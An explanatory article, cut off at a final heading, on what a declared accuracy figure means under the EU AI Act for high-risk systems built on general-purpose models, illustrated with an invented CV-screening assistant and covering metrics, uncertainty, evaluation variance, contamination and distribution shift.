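# What a single declared performance figure can mean for general-purpose AI models

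## What must a provider declare, and where do general-purpose models fit?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans a few uses, and a larger group of systems, classed as high-risk, may go on the market only if their makers meet a list of requirements. One requirement is to tell buyers, in the instructions for use, the system's level of accuracy and the metric used to measure it. A metric is a rule for calculating a number from a system's outputs and the correct answers.

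That duty is easiest to picture for a system that does one job, but many high-risk systems now run on general-purpose models, which can do many jobs and go into many products. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on such models. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, the Council and the Parliament added one during the negotiations, and it covers large language models such as OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini. The Act therefore has separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and only the rules for high-risk systems include the duty to declare accuracy.

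The example from here on is an invented product. A software company sells employers an assistant that reads job applicants' CVs and recommends whom to invite to an interview. The assistant uses a general-purpose model that a large developer trained and that the software company pays to access. The company has added its own instructions to the model, a screen for recruiters and a link to the employer's database of applications. The instructions for use describe the assistant as "92% accurate", which is the declared figure. Under the Act, the software company is the provider because it places the system on the market, and each employer is a deployer because it uses the system under its own authority.

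### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Robustness means, roughly, how well performance holds up under errors, disturbances, changes or attacks. The Article sets no numerical minimum, but a provider whose system is right 70% of the time may have to defend that figure as appropriate for the system's purpose. The third paragraph requires the provider to declare "levels of accuracy" and "accuracy metrics", both in the plural, so the text does not force a provider to give a single headline number.

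The Article's fourth paragraph covers robustness. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, particularly those that come from interaction with people or other systems. Providers may use backup arrangements, among other means, to achieve this. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must also limit the risk that the system's biased outputs are fed back to it as inputs.

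*Article 13*, in the European Commission's online version, sets the more demanding requirement for a declared figure. It governs the instructions for use, which must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested and validated the system "and which can be expected". This makes two claims. The first is about how the system performed in testing, which the provider can settle by producing its test records. The second is about how the system will perform at the deployer's premises, where the provider has usually tested nothing. The instructions must also state any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected level.

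The law already requires more than a number. If the software company knows that its assistant does worse on scanned CVs than on typed ones, the instructions must mention this. Other points of the same Article require the instructions to include, where appropriate, the system's performance for the specific groups of people the provider intends it to be used on, and specifications for the input data. A recital of the EU AI Act (part of its explanatory preamble, not binding by itself) treats limitations of performance as part of what a deployer needs to know. *Recital 74* urges providers to communicate expected performance clearly, "free of misunderstandings or misleading statements".

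The Article leaves open how precise the warning must be. It requires the provider to name the circumstances, but does not expressly require it to measure how much each one lowers the level. "Accuracy may be lower for scanned documents" would seem to satisfy the wording, but an employer with many scans would still not know how much lower.

Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, requires more detail. The provider must document its testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, and its metrics and why they suit the system, and must include dated and signed test reports. It must also record the system's accuracy for specific persons or groups and its overall expected accuracy. But this documentation is for the authorities and the bodies that assess conformity. The employer who buys the CV assistant receives the instructions for use, which include the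 group figures only "when appropriate". An inspector may therefore have much more information about the 92% figure than the recruiter who relies on it.

### Models, systems and who counts as the provider

All of these duties apply to high-risk AI systems, and the Act distinguishes general-purpose models from systems. In its FAQ on the Act, the European Commission describes a model as an essential component that needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The Commission presumes that a model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and can generate language, or images or video from text.

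A system becomes high-risk mainly through its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider has in mind, including its context and conditions. The provider defines that purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Annex III of the Act lists eight sensitive areas and particular uses within each. According to the Commission, a system must match one of the listed uses, and just operating in one of the areas is not enough. The list includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so the CV assistant is a high-risk system. The model inside it has no intended purpose of this kind, and its developer has no duty under Articles 13 and 15 to declare the model's accuracy.

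Article 53 requires the developer to keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, and to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Annexes XI and XII list the required contents. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code whose transparency chapter Oliver and Bommasani chaired, provides a Model Documentation Form for this information. Its fields include the model's architecture and size, the kinds of input and output it handles, its intended uses, the origin of its training data and the energy used in training, but none covers how often the model is right.

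Some of the Form does not reach the software company. Boxes beside each field show who may see the answer. The description of how the developer trained the model goes to the authorities on request, while the companies that build on the model get the general type and provenance of the data. These companies may ask for more, and a developer that has signed the Code must supply it, normally within 14 days, if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act. They could obtain test results this way, but not when the developer has released the model under a free and open-source licence, because the Act exempts such models from these documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. For models that do pose systemic risk, Annex XI requires a description of evaluation strategies and results, but this belongs to the file for the AI Office, and the results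 concern the model rather than any CV assistant built on it.

The software company must therefore establish and defend the 92% figure, because it became the provider when it placed the assistant on the market under its own name. Article 25 creates a second way to become a provider. Suppose an employer buys an office chatbot sold for drafting and summarising, and its personnel department starts using it to rank job applicants. As Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, a deployer that repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use takes on a provider's obligations. So does one that puts its own brand on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it. The original supplier then ceases to be the provider of that system, but it must still cooperate and hand over necessary information unless it had clearly ruled out any change to a high-risk use.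 A personnel department in this position must do the same testing and documentation as a software company, and will probably be far less equipped for it.

If the software company trains the model further on a collection of CVs, it could in principle also become the provider of a modified general-purpose model. The Commission's indicative threshold for this is additional training that uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Few companies that build recruitment tools will come near it, so they will usually be in the same position as the company in the example, fully responsible for the system but with only partial information about the model.

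### "Accuracy" as the ability to do a task

The Act does not define accuracy. The fullest official explanation is in the Commission's May 2023 request that CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, write the technical standards for high-risk systems. In that request, accuracy means an AI system's capability to perform the task its makers designed it for. The Commission distinguishes this from statistical accuracy, the share of correct answers, which it treats as one of several possible metrics.

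The wide definition makes sense because the European Commission's *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022) already had to cover every kind of high-risk system in one document. The share of correct answers suits a system that sorts cases into two categories, but not one that estimates a quantity, where the size of the error matters, and still less one that writes a paragraph. All three can be judged by their ability to do the task they were designed for.

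But the definition depends on the task a system was designed for, and a general-purpose model has no single such task. The Model Documentation Form's examples of intended uses include translation, creative content generation, data analysis and programming assistance. A model may be excellent at translation and mediocre at data analysis. Setting one accuracy level for the whole model would require choosing which tasks count and how much weight each gets, and neither the Act nor the request supplies those weights.

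The Act largely avoids the problem by attaching accuracy to the system, since the CV assistant does have a task, and this is why the duty makes sense at all. But a declared figure can still leave out some of what the system does. The provider writes the intended purpose and can write it broadly ("supports recruitment"), so the 92% may describe only part of what the customer has bought. The assistant also keeps most of the underlying model's abilities. A recruiter can ask it to summarise a career, compare two finalists or draft a rejection letter, and a figure measured on invite-or-reject recommendations covers none of these tasks.

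### Standards and dates

Providers were meant to have detailed harmonised standards by now. The European standards bodies write these at the Commission's request, and the Official Journal of the EU then lists them. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it has met the matching legal requirement, which is known as a presumption of conformity. According to European Parliament Research, the standards bodies missed the first deadline of April 2025 and then the extended deadline of August 2025.

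*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union and better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, citing the late standards as one reason. According to the law firm Cooley, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in Annex III, which include employment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Until the rules apply, providers have no legal duty under Article 15 to declare anything.

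Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that Annex III systems already on the market before December 2027 must meet the requirements only if they are substantially modified afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If the software company sells its assistant to private employers in 2026 and leaves the design materially unchanged, its 92% figure remains a voluntary statement.

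The standard that matters most here is the one on accuracy, now Part 4, prEN 18229-4, a project that began on 4 August 2026 according to the register of DIN, the German standards institute. Robustness is Part 5, prEN 18229-5, with the same starting date in DIN's entry for it. The Commission's request lists accuracy and robustness as separate items, the sixth and the seventh, as StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* shows in a call for experts, but the standards bodies at first planned to treat them together. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry has a joint Part 2, prEN 18229-2, starting in May 2025. The Serbian institute's record, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), gives 6 January 2026 as the close of the comment period on the joint text. The plan had changed by July 2026, when a Luxembourg overview, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization*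 (2026), listed Part 2 as transparency and Part 3 as human oversight, with no separate part for accuracy. Older references to "18229-2" on accuracy are to the abandoned joint part.

Neither part had become a harmonised standard by October 2026. European Parliament Research counted only one for the whole Act, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes Part 4 as covering terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for accuracy, not specific to any sector. A document like this can require a company to justify its metric, but it is unlikely to choose the metric for CV screening or set the level that is good enough. The Luxembourg list also includes an international project on evaluating the accuracy of natural language processing systems. That is closer to what the CV assistant does, but it was also still under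 development. The Commission has not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points their developers to the Code of Practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

Article 15(2) also requires the Commission to work with metrology authorities, which oversee weights and measures, to encourage, "as appropriate", the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. It sets no deadline, names no benchmark, and does not oblige providers to use one. Recital 74 draws a comparison with EU law on weighing instruments. The comparison is only partly apt, because an inspector can test a shop's scales with a certified kilogram, but there is no equivalent standard for testing a CV screener.

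### Where a figure like 92% comes from

The software company does have a test set, a collection of cases with known correct answers that it keeps for measuring performance. Suppose it contains 1,000 past applications from several employers. Experienced recruiters have marked each one "invite" or "do not invite", and the company treats their verdicts as correct. The assistant reads the same applications, and its verdict matches the recruiters' on 920 of them. The metric is the number of matches divided by the number of cases, which gives 92%. Another metric, such as the share of suitable applicants the assistant finds, would probably give a different number from the same test.

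The company cares about those 1,000 CVs only because they stand in for others. BSI, the British standards body, states in a text on neural networks, the technology behind today's general-purpose models, that performance on some inputs does not necessarily represent performance on others, and that testing every input is not feasible because there are too many or because the field of use is open. How far a test result carries over depends on the distribution, which is how often each kind of case, with its correct answer, occurs in a given setting. If the distribution in the setting of use differs from the one in the test, statisticians call this distribution shift.

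Suppose that 900 of the test CVs came from people with a steady career in one line of work, and the assistant judged 855 of them (95%) correctly. The other 100 came from people changing careers, and it judged 65 of them (65%) correctly, which brings the total to 920. Now a hospital group buys the assistant to recruit support staff, and half of its applicants are changing careers. If the assistant is as accurate as before on each kind of CV, its overall accuracy at the hospital is half of 95% plus half of 65%, or 80%, even though the software is the same and the test was honest.

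Under Article 13 this would be a known circumstance that affects the expected level, because the company has both partial results in its files. The instructions would therefore have to mention career changers. The hospital would still need both partial results and a count of its own applicants to get from 92% to 80%.

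## What does an accuracy figure estimate?

The drop from 92% to 80% at the hospital came entirely from the mix of applicants. But the software company had to make several decisions before it could declare any percentage, and other reasonable decisions would have produced a different percentage for the same software. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four: which metric to use, how to balance several metrics against each other, what data to measure them on, and what score is good enough. The paper calls them "techno-normative" because each is a technical step that also settles which mistakes matter and how much.

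### Four choices behind one percentage

Their running example is software that checks pictures of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The makers of one real app claimed 99.8% accuracy. Suppose that 0.2% of moles are malignant, or 20 in every 10,000. A program that always answers "benign" would be right about the other 9,980, so it would also be 99.8% accurate, but it would miss all 20 cancers. The real app may be far better, but nobody can tell from the percentage alone.

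Accuracy has this weakness whenever one answer is much more common than the other, as is usually the case with job applications. Suppose the recruiters marked 150 of the company's 1,000 test CVs "invite" and the other 850 "do not invite". An assistant that rejects everybody would score 85%. The company's assistant scores 92%, so it makes 80 mistakes. The table shows two ways it could make them. Recall is the share of suitable applicants that the assistant finds, and precision is the share of its recommendations that are right.

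| Version of the assistant | Suitable applicants it finds | Unsuitable applicants it recommends | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90 of 150 | 20 of 850 | 92% | 60% | 82% |
| Generous | 140 of 150 | 70 of 850 | 92% | 93% | 67% |

An employer with more good applicants than it can interview may prefer the strict version, because it wastes few interviews. Applicants would prefer the generous version, which turns away 10 suitable people instead of 60. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Few people would accept that for melanoma, where a false alarm means an unnecessary examination and some anxiety, but a miss can leave a cancer untreated. A developer can weight one kind of mistake more heavily, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that any such weight assumes a rate at which a patient's death can be traded off against the efficiency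 of a health service, which is ethically controversial.

A company that measures both recall and precision must then decide whether to combine them. The usual way is the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 69% for the strict version and 78% for the generous one. Developers can adjust the formula to favour recall or precision, but the adjustment is non-linear, and an outsider who sees only the final score would struggle to work out which they had favoured. Separate figures are easier to interpret, but the company must then set a minimum for each. The AI Act has a rule on separate figures for groups of people but, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note, no explicit equivalent for different metrics.

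Developers commonly select test data by stratified sampling, which keeps chosen characteristics in the same proportions as in the whole collection. This works well for one or two characteristics. But two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and two diagnoses make 80 combinations, so 1,000 cases leave only 12 or 13 for each on average. Developers often match the proportions of each characteristic separately instead, and the result for, say, older black women may then depend on a handful of cases. A different problem arises when one patient contributes several pictures. Some may end up in the training data and others in the test data, which makes the test a less reliable measure of performance on new patients. The software company could have the same problem if a person applied to three of the employers that supplied its CVs.

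The minimum acceptable score depends on what the system replaces. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists examine high-risk patients every year. Software that takes over those examinations would have to do better than the dermatologists, while software that only supports family doctors could be useful with a lower score. The required score also depends on whether the software is compared with the average dermatologist or the best one. For the CV assistant, 92% might be enough for sorting applications that a recruiter will read anyway, but too low for rejecting applicants without human review.

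### One fixed test, or all the questions like it

If the company sets its minimum at 90%, a score of 92% seems to pass. But the score comes from 1,000 particular CVs, and another 1,000 would have given a slightly different score. How confident the company can be in the pass depends on what the 92% is meant to estimate.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed this problem in February 2026 in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. The report distinguishes two kinds of accuracy for benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions on which developers compare models. Benchmark accuracy is the expected share of correct answers on one such set, while generalized accuracy is the expected share across the wider population of similar questions that the set represents. The software company's customers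 need generalized accuracy, because they have no interest in the 1,000 test CVs themselves.

The best single estimate of both is usually about the same number, the average score, but the uncertainty around it differs, and evaluators often get this wrong. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of the 198 difficult science questions in the GPQA-Diamond benchmark in one run. The textbook standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the score and n is the number of questions. For this model, it is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 198, or about 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, about 5.6 points, so it runs from 74.4% to 85.6%. For 92% on 1,000 CVs, the same formula gives 1.7 points either way, so the interval runs from 90.3% to 93.7%, with its lower end just above the company's minimum. Halving the width of an interval takes four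 times as many questions.

This interval suits generalized accuracy because it accounts for the chance that the evaluator happened to pick easy or hard questions. It is too wide for benchmark accuracy, because the 198 questions are fixed and only the model's answers can vary between runs.

Two imaginary models show the difference. The first always answers the same four-fifths of the questions correctly and always fails the rest. Its benchmark accuracy has no uncertainty, since every run gives the same result, but its generalized accuracy is uncertain by 5.6 points however many runs are made. The second model has an 80% chance of success on every question. After a single run, its benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy are both uncertain by 5.6 points. With five runs per question, both uncertainties fall to about 2.5 points. They are equal because the model has the same chance of success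 on every question, so the choice of questions adds no uncertainty.

Real models fall between the two. With n questions and K runs of each, the variance of the average score as an estimate of generalized accuracy is B/n + W/(nK), where B is the variance between questions in the model's chance of success and W is the average variance between runs of the same question. For benchmark accuracy, the B/n term drops out. Extra runs reduce only W/(nK), so an evaluator who wants to reduce B/n has to find more questions.

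Keller and colleagues also apply generalized linear mixed models, which are well established in other fields but uncommon in AI evaluation. In a simple version, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer equals the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. (A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one.) The evaluator treats the difficulties as random draws from one distribution, usually a bell curve, and fits all models and questions together, so every model's answers are used to estimate how hard each question is. The evaluator then averages the predicted success rate over the distribution of difficulties to get generalized accuracy. This method makes more assumptions than plain averaging, though evaluators can check some of them against the data. If the bell curve describes the difficulties poorly, the method's narrower intervals are too narrow.

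The authors tried this on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond; BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks; and Global-MMLU Lite, which tests knowledge in many languages. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, all the methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. The intervals were widest with the simple formula, narrower with repeated runs, and narrowest with the mixed model. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For such a pair, the results show that one model is better on the benchmark's 198 questions, but not that it would be better on new questions of the same kind.

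The question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to the fitted difficulties, which reflect how hard each question was for the models. Different questions may be hard for people and for models, or the writers may have misjudged difficulty even for people.

### What the error bar leaves out

The 5.6 points cover only sampling error, which is chance variation in the choice of questions and in the model's answers. Even as a measure of sampling error, the figure depends on treating the questions as a random sample. GPQA-Diamond was not drawn at random from all science questions, and the software company's CVs come from employers that were willing to share them. The interval does not account for any difference between those employers' applicants and other employers' applicants.

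The interval also doesn't account for the possibility that the test measures the wrong thing. NIST gives the example of claims about mathematical reasoning that are based on accuracy on mathematics problems. In the CV test, the recruiters' verdicts count as correct, but the recruiters may be poor at predicting who will do a job well.

Finally, the interval does not account for the evaluator's choices about how to run the test. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, names three that can change a score enough to reverse a ranking: the wording of the prompt, the model used to judge the answers, and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. Standard intervals leave out all three, and Messing finds that the problem gets worse with more data. Suppose the company's wording scores three points above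 the average of equally sensible wordings. With 1,000 CVs, the interval is 1.7 points either way and already misses that average. With 100,000 CVs, it would be less than 0.2 points either way, and the company would be much more certain of a figure still three points too high. A developer can also raise its score deliberately by trying twenty wordings and reporting only the best result.

Formatting alone can change a model's score by tens of points. Before asking a model the real question, evaluators often show it a few solved examples, separated by a character of their choice. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), at Meta and New York University, tried 30 different separators and changed nothing else. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from history to mathematics, the gap between the best and the worst character was 18.3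 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 78.59% with "@" and 32.97% with a question mark. The choice of character could put any of the three smaller models in first place. A Llama model almost nine times larger than Llama-3.1-8B was just as sensitive.

These gaps are between extremes, and they overstate the variation an ordinary evaluator would see. GPT-4o averaged 69.30% across all the characters, with a standard deviation of 8.80 points, so the question mark was an outlier. The researchers also deliberately used a plain procedure that did not aim for the best scores, and all of these models date from 2024. When the prompt specified the separator, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose by 14.2 points, which suggests that much of the loss came from misreading the layout rather than from missing knowledge. Still, a standard deviation of 8.80 points from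 punctuation is about three times the 2.8-point standard error in the GPQA-Diamond example.

The grader is another source of variation. A computer can mark a multiple-choice answer by comparing letters, but free text needs a judge. In automated evaluations the judge is often another language model, according to good-practice guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for measuring advanced AI. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) analysed 350,000 scores that nine judge models gave to answers from a range of AI systems, and found that some judges consistently favour particular systems. If this favouritism adds variance v to the result, a panel of J judges reduces it to v/J, but adding questions does not reduce it. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions, a single current judge could not reach the conventional standard of reliability however many questions it marked,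 and five judges were needed to reach it.

The marking instructions also mattered. To reach the same standard on MT-Bench, Anand would have needed 18 judges from the full panel with a generic scoring guide, but only three with the benchmark's own template, scale and reference answers. Asking judges which of two answers was better, instead of asking for a score, removed nearly all of the favouritism but made judges favour whichever answer came first. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often in first position than in second.

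The same reasoning applies to human judges, such as the recruiters the software company used. If one recruiter marked all 1,000 CVs, that person's preferences affect the 92% figure, and having the same recruiter mark another 10,000 would not remove that effect. The company would learn more from a few hundred CVs marked by several recruiters.

### Equal accuracy, different failures

In NIST's work on mixed models, a group of AI models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. One consists of word problems about small tables of data, and the other asks whether an argument is logically valid. On the table problems, the models tended to get a given question right every time or wrong every time. On the arguments, they were more likely to get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next.

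A research group at Princeton University has built measures of such differences for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a web browser or a database. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines twelve metrics under four headings: consistency (whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task), robustness (whether it copes with rewording, changed formats and faulty tools), predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how often it breaks rules, and how badly).

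Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's repeated runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Suppose two versions of the CV assistant each judge the same ten CVs five times. Version A is right about the same eight CVs every time and wrong about the other two every time. Version B is right about each CV four times out of five. Both give 40 correct verdicts out of 50, so both are 80% accurate, but A's consistency is 1 and B's is (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36.

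With version A, the company can examine the two failures, perhaps find that both applicants were changing careers, and add a warning to the instructions. Version B has no such pattern to warn about, and a rejected applicant might have been invited if the recruiter had run it again. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that a fixed set of failures allows targeted fixes and that unpredictable failures rule out reliable use. The second claim seems too strong for simple yes-or-no verdicts. If version B's errors are independent from run to run, the company can run it five times on each CV and take the majority verdict, which would be right about 94% of the time. Repeated runs would not help version A, because it fails on the same CVs each time. However, five runs cost five times as much as one, and they don't help if an agent's first run has already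 deleted a file or sent a rejection letter.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The version they described to NIST covered 14. They used two benchmarks: GAIA, with 165 tasks for a general assistant, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service at an airline. Each agent attempted every task five times. To remove deliberate randomness, the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, but results still varied because of rounding in the arithmetic and changes in server load.

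Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents handled faulty tools well but had more trouble with instructions that the researchers had reworded in the way people type, with abbreviations and small mistakes. Most leading models lost little accuracy from the rewording on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on the more open-ended tasks in GAIA. The newest models did somewhat better, so the fragility that Su and colleagues found in 2024 models has probably lessened but not disappeared. Newer models' stated confidence also came closer to their real success rate, but on GAIA they became no better at predicting which tasks they would fail.

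Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for a general claim, and one of them was very small. Earlier researchers had found errors, including wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so the main analysis used only the other 26. Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set with the clean one and found significantly higher accuracy on the clean tasks, so errors in the benchmark had caused some of the failures recorded on the full set.

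They also gave the agents only one set of tools and control software per benchmark, and they warn that another set could produce a qualitatively different result. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) repeats the same prompts under different search conditions to separate the effect of web search from ordinary variation between runs. For the CV assistant, a score for the bare model would leave out the company's instructions and the database link.

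The model can also change while the product keeps its name. Rabanser and colleagues note that developers release updates often, and each one may alter reliability in ways that accuracy does not capture. Su and colleagues focused on openly available models partly because companies such as OpenAI process requests in undisclosed ways and may route them to different models. The software company rents its model, so its 92% was measured on whichever version answered on the day of the test. Without a date and a version number, an employer cannot tell whether it is using the same version.

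Repeated runs would reveal much of this, but Anand checked 628 papers and found that fewer than one in four stated whether the evaluation ran more than once. One obstacle is cost, which a statistical model in *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) could reduce. The model describes how success rates vary across tasks, and its estimates from five runs per task closely followed those from 80. The same method can estimate how much a score varies with the wording of the prompt. Another obstacle is that a service may return a stored response instead of running the model again. When Anand first asked the judge models to score the same answers again, 99.8% of the repeat scores were exact copies because the service relaying the requests had stored the earlier responses. A company that tested its assistant through such a service could mistake stored responses for consistency.

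### Questions the model has already seen

All of this assumes that the model has to work out the answers. Developers train general-purpose models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks and their solutions are available. A model that has seen the questions in training may remember the answers, a problem known as contamination. Its score then still reflects how it would do on the same questions, but overstates how it would do on new ones. In NIST's terms, benchmark accuracy can stay high while generalized accuracy is much lower, and the usual interval does not reflect this gap.

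Deleting the published questions from the training data does not solve this, because an exact search would miss paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions, and text that other models produced after seeing the questions (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*). The paper also proposes a way to detect the effect. One copy of a model passes a question on as completely as it can to a second copy, which answers it. In the comparison condition, several copies each delete part of the question, rewrite the rest and add irrelevant material, and the answering copy sees only their combined output. Several models gave better answers in the comparison condition, by differing amounts, even though damaging a question should not improve the answers. The researchers take this as a sign that scattered hints had triggered recall of the benchmark.

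The inference is plausible but uncertain. Several damaged copies may together preserve a detail that the single faithful copy dropped, though the authors expect this effect to be minor. The test also used only 100 questions, so a score of 80% would have a standard error of four percentage points. The experiment better supports the more modest conclusion that two models with similar scores may deserve different degrees of trust.

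The software company is in a better position here than the developers of the big models, because its 1,000 CVs were never on the internet, but it can still contaminate its own test. If its engineers adjust the assistant's instructions every week and keep whatever raises the score on those CVs, they gradually fit the assistant to the test, even though the model has never trained on any of the CVs. The declared figure should then come from CVs the engineers have not used.

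For models in general, the obvious remedy is to have somebody else hold the questions and keep them secret. In July 2026 NIST (2026) announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, a voluntary programme that tests models on sequestered data, which developers cannot see or train on. Organisations can submit a model for testing, or contribute an unpublished dataset and a task to perform on it. The programme started with three tests and results from a single model. The initial tasks all involve analysing images, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. In its road map for the programme, NIST (2026) promises to publish each model's scores with the metric and measures of uncertainty, and hopes eventually to have hundreds of tasks.

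Keeping test tasks secret protects against memorised answers, but it does not make a small set of tasks representative of others. NIST's *FAQs* caution that performance should not be expected to be similar on new data and tasks. None of the three opening tests involves recruitment. Employers could in principle contribute past job applications that no developer has seen. NIST would then measure leading models on them, but not the assistant that the software company had built around one of those models.

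## What does the figure say once the inputs change?

The software company took its 1,000 test CVs from certain employers in certain years, but the assistant will read CVs from other employers in later years. How well the 92% predicts the assistant's performance for those employers depends on how their applications differ from the test CVs.

### Three kinds of shift

Every test case pairs an input x, here the CV, with its correct answer y, here "invite" or "do not invite". Statisticians can split the distribution of these pairs in two ways. The first, p(x)p(y|x), multiplies how common each input is by how often each answer is right for that input. The second, p(y)p(x|y), multiplies how common each answer is by how often each input occurs among the cases with that answer.

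Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. Different CVs arrive, but any given CV would still deserve the same verdict. The hospital group with many career changers was an example. Under label shift, p(y) changes but p(x|y) does not. If a firm advertises a high salary and thousands of unqualified people apply, a smaller share of applicants are suitable, but the CVs within each group, suitable and unsuitable, look the same as before. Under concept shift, p(y|x) itself changes, so the same CV now deserves a different verdict, perhaps because the law no longer requires a licence for the job. A move to a new employer can easily involve all three.

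Covariate shift is the easiest to correct for. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) explains that a developer can weight each test case by how much more common that input is in the new setting. The hospital calculation in effect did this by counting each career changer's test CV five times, because career changers were five times as common there as in the test. This weighting makes the estimate less certain, because half of it now depends on only 100 CVs. The 95% interval around the hospital's 80% is about 4.7 points either way, compared with 1.7 points for the original 92%.

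No weighting can correct for concept shift, because some of the old answers are now wrong. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives an example from German tenancy law. A landlord ends a lease and the tenant objects by email. Before 1 January 2025, the objection was invalid because the Civil Code required a signed document. An email is now enough, so a model that learned the old rule gives the wrong answer.

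### When one answer becomes rare

Label shift can move two metrics in opposite directions. Take a medical test with a sensitivity (the medical name for recall) of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, which means that it clears 95% of the people who don't have the disease. If π is the prevalence, the share of people tested who have the disease, then:

accuracy = 0.90π + 0.95(1 − π)

share of alarms that are right = 0.90π / (0.90π + 0.05(1 − π))

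The second quantity is the test's precision. The table applies both formulas to 10,000 people.

| Prevalence | People with the disease | Detected | False alarms | Accuracy | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 92.5% | 94.7% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 94.5% | 66.7% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 495 | 95.0% | 15.4% |

Accuracy rises as prevalence falls because healthy people make up a larger share of the total, and the test is slightly more accurate for them. But while nearly all positive results are correct at 50% prevalence, more than four in five are false at 1%.

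The same would happen with the strict version of the CV assistant. If only 30 of 1,000 applicants were suitable, instead of 150, and recall and specificity stayed the same, accuracy would rise from 92% to about 96.5% and precision would fall from 82% to about 44%. The system would then beat its declared figure, even though more than half of the people it recommended would be unsuitable.

In practice, sensitivity and specificity often change too. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. They set each system's alarm threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, and between 13% and 26% of the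 alarms were correct. Prevalence alone does not explain the differences. Sepsis was rarest at MetroHealth in Cleveland, at 1.8% of the encounters analysed, yet 20% of alarms there were correct. At the University of Michigan the prevalence was 4.1%, but only 13% of alarms were correct, because specificity was 83% compared with MetroHealth's 96%. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from a risk score of 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could have caught far more or far fewer cases.

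### A limit on the damage

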